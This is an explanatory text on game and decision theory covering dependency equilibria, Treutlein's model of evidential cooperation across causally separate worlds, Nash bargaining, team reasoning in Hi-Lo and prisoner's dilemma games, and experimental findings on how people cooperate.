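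However, every Nash equilibrium is also a dependency equilibrium, including mutual defection, and some dependency equilibria are worse than any Nash equilibrium. For example, two friends may each go to one of two parties and enjoy the evening only if they meet. If each believes that the other will be at the opposite party whichever one they choose, neither choice is better, because neither could lead to a meeting. The friends are then in a dependency equilibrium in which they never meet.

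Spohn argues that the concept doesn't require each player's choice to influence the other's, because the two choices could have a common cause. Spohn and colleagues point out that the criminals in the original story have a long history of joint crimes and may have formed linked beliefs before the police separated them.

Spohn adds that players are free to break the link, in which case they defect. A causal decision theorist will ask why they wouldn't break it, since their shared history is over by the time they choose. Dependency equilibrium specifies the beliefs that would make cooperation stable, but not whether the players should act on them.

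### Compromise between players who want different things

Two copies in a symmetric game agree on which joint outcome is best. Players who reason alike but have different goals also need to find a compromise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies an extreme case in which the players live in parts of the universe that cannot affect each other. They care about what happens elsewhere, so they could all gain if each spent some resources on the others' goals. They cannot communicate or enforce an agreement, but a player who compromises gets evidence that similar players elsewhere do the same.

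The model has a large number of players of different types, and each type has its own goals. Suppose there are two types in matching situations. Each player has one unit of resources and spends a share $x$ of it on the other type's goals. The benefit is the square root of the amount spent, so the first resources spent on a goal do the most good. If a player thinks that any other player belongs to the other type with probability $b$, the expected benefit from each of the other players is

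$$(1-b)\sqrt{1-x} + b\sqrt{x}.$$

If $b = 1/2$, players do best by splitting their resources equally, which gives 41 percent more than if nobody compromised. If $b = 1/4$, they should spend only 10 percent on the other type, and they gain about 5 percent. Treutlein finds that gains fall more slowly if benefits follow a logarithmic curve instead.

An equal compromise is the natural choice here because the types are in matching situations. When their situations differ, there may be many efficient compromises, each better for some types than for others. Treutlein shows that to reach one of them, all the players must maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's payoffs, so they must choose the same weights without talking. They could put all the payoffs on a common scale and add them up, but this can leave some players worse off than if nobody had compromised.

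Treutlein suggests that players might instead converge on the Nash bargaining solution. With two players, it maximizes

$$(u_1 - d_1)(u_2 - d_2),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the payoffs without an agreement. Suppose two players can divide 10 points. If both would otherwise get nothing, the solution gives them 5 each. If the first would otherwise get 4, it gives them 7 and 3.

The result therefore depends on what would happen without an agreement, which is unclear for players who never bargain. They might assume a Nash equilibrium, or the outcome they would reach if each made threats to strengthen their bargaining position. Both assumptions lead to dependency equilibria, so they cannot use that concept to choose between the two. If they assume threats, the compromise can be worse than a Nash equilibrium.

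A compromise among all the players may also break down because a smaller group can do better on its own, as when three players divide a sum of money. Treutlein proves that a stable compromise always exists if each player's payoff is the sum of separate contributions from each player, and if a group that leaves expects the others to choose the efficient response that is worst for the group. If the others would instead respond with a Nash equilibrium, a stable compromise may not exist, because cooperation between two players can harm a third.

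### Asking what "we" should do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a common view of the puzzle as a conflict between individual and group rationality. Some economists and philosophers think that players can reason directly as a group, even without a way to communicate. Their main example is simpler than the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, two friends want to meet at one of two parties, and both prefer party A:

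| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists call this type of game Hi-Lo. Choosing the better party, A, carries no extra risk, unlike hunting the stag. Against someone equally likely to go to either party, A has an expected payoff of 1.5 and B has an expected payoff of 1.

Even so, looking for a best reply doesn't by itself select A. Ann should go to B if she is more than 60 percent sure that Bob will, which depends on whether he is more than 60 percent sure that she will, and so on without end. According to the textbook, a player can coherently expect the other to go to B, although it is hard to see how a rational player would come to expect it.

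Michael Bacharach, Robert Sugden and Natalie Gold developed a theory of team reasoning that avoids this regress. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?", finds the strategy profile that is best for the group, and plays their own part in it. In the party game, the best profile is (A, A), so each friend goes to A without having to predict what the other will do.

Coalition-proof equilibrium also selects (A, A), just as it selects hunting the stag. Team reasoning lets each friend compare the joint outcomes without discussing them with the other.

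In the prisoner's dilemma, a team that wants the highest total payoff chooses (C, C). Team reasoners need enough other players who reason the same way, but they don't have to be copies of each other or treat their own choices as evidence about the others' choices. Suppose that a share $w$ of the population reasons as a team and everyone else defects. Each team reasoner expects $2w$ if they all cooperate and gets 1 if they all defect, so they benefit from cooperating only if $w > 1/2$. In Sugden's version of the theory, players need some assurance that the others will do their part.

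The answer also depends on who is included in "we". When three players divide a fixed sum, a team of all three has no reason to prefer one division to another, because the total is always the same. A team of two would leave the third player with nothing.

### Whether team reasoning only changes the payoffs

One objection is that team reasoners are simply people who care about the group, so the matrix should show different payoffs. We can test this by giving each player the total of both players' original payoffs. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes:

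| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Cooperation is now a dominant strategy, so the objection is right in this game. Players who care about the total will cooperate without any special form of reasoning.

The party game changes much less:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff has doubled, but (B, B) is still an equilibrium. A friend who expects the other to go to B should go there too, however much the two care about each other. So team reasoning must involve more than a change in payoffs.

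This does not make it rational to reason as a team. Some critics doubt that rationality alone can require anyone to identify with a group, and think such a requirement would have to come from morality. Other kinds of reasoning can also explain choosing party A. A player who thinks the other will choose at random does best to go to A, and so does a player who expects the other to think this way.

### What people do

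According to Colman (2003), people in experiments cooperate more, and earn more, than they would if they were strictly rational in the standard sense. But a general tendency to cooperate does not show which kind of reasoning produced it.

In a prisoner's dilemma experiment that Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky published in 1992, 3 percent of players cooperated when they learned that the other had defected, 16 percent when they learned that the other had cooperated, and 37 percent when they did not know what the other had done. Concern for the total payoff cannot explain this pattern by itself, because it gives the same reason to cooperate in all three cases. Some players may have felt that their own choice was tied to the other player's until they learned what the other had chosen.

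People also tend to expect others to choose as they do. Spohn and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Lee Ross and others, who called this the false consensus effect, and a 2016 experiment by Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant that found it again. Economists generally regard it as an error, but some of it could be reasonable, because someone who knows nothing about a group of strangers can treat their own choice as a sample of one.

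In the prisoner's dilemma used here, such a small sample would not justify cooperating. Suppose Ann initially thinks every rate of cooperation from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If she counts her own choice as one observation, the probability that Bob cooperates is 2/3 if she cooperates and 1/3 if she defects. The difference is 1/3, but the evidential calculation favors cooperating only when the difference is more than 1/2. She would expect 1.33 from cooperating and 1.67 from defecting.

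The evidence for team reasoning is mixed. In 2010, Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden published two experiments on how people coordinate without communicating. One strongly supported team reasoning, while the other supported the rival idea that players guess what others would choose if they gave it little thought, and respond to that guess. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that how people reason depends on the setting.
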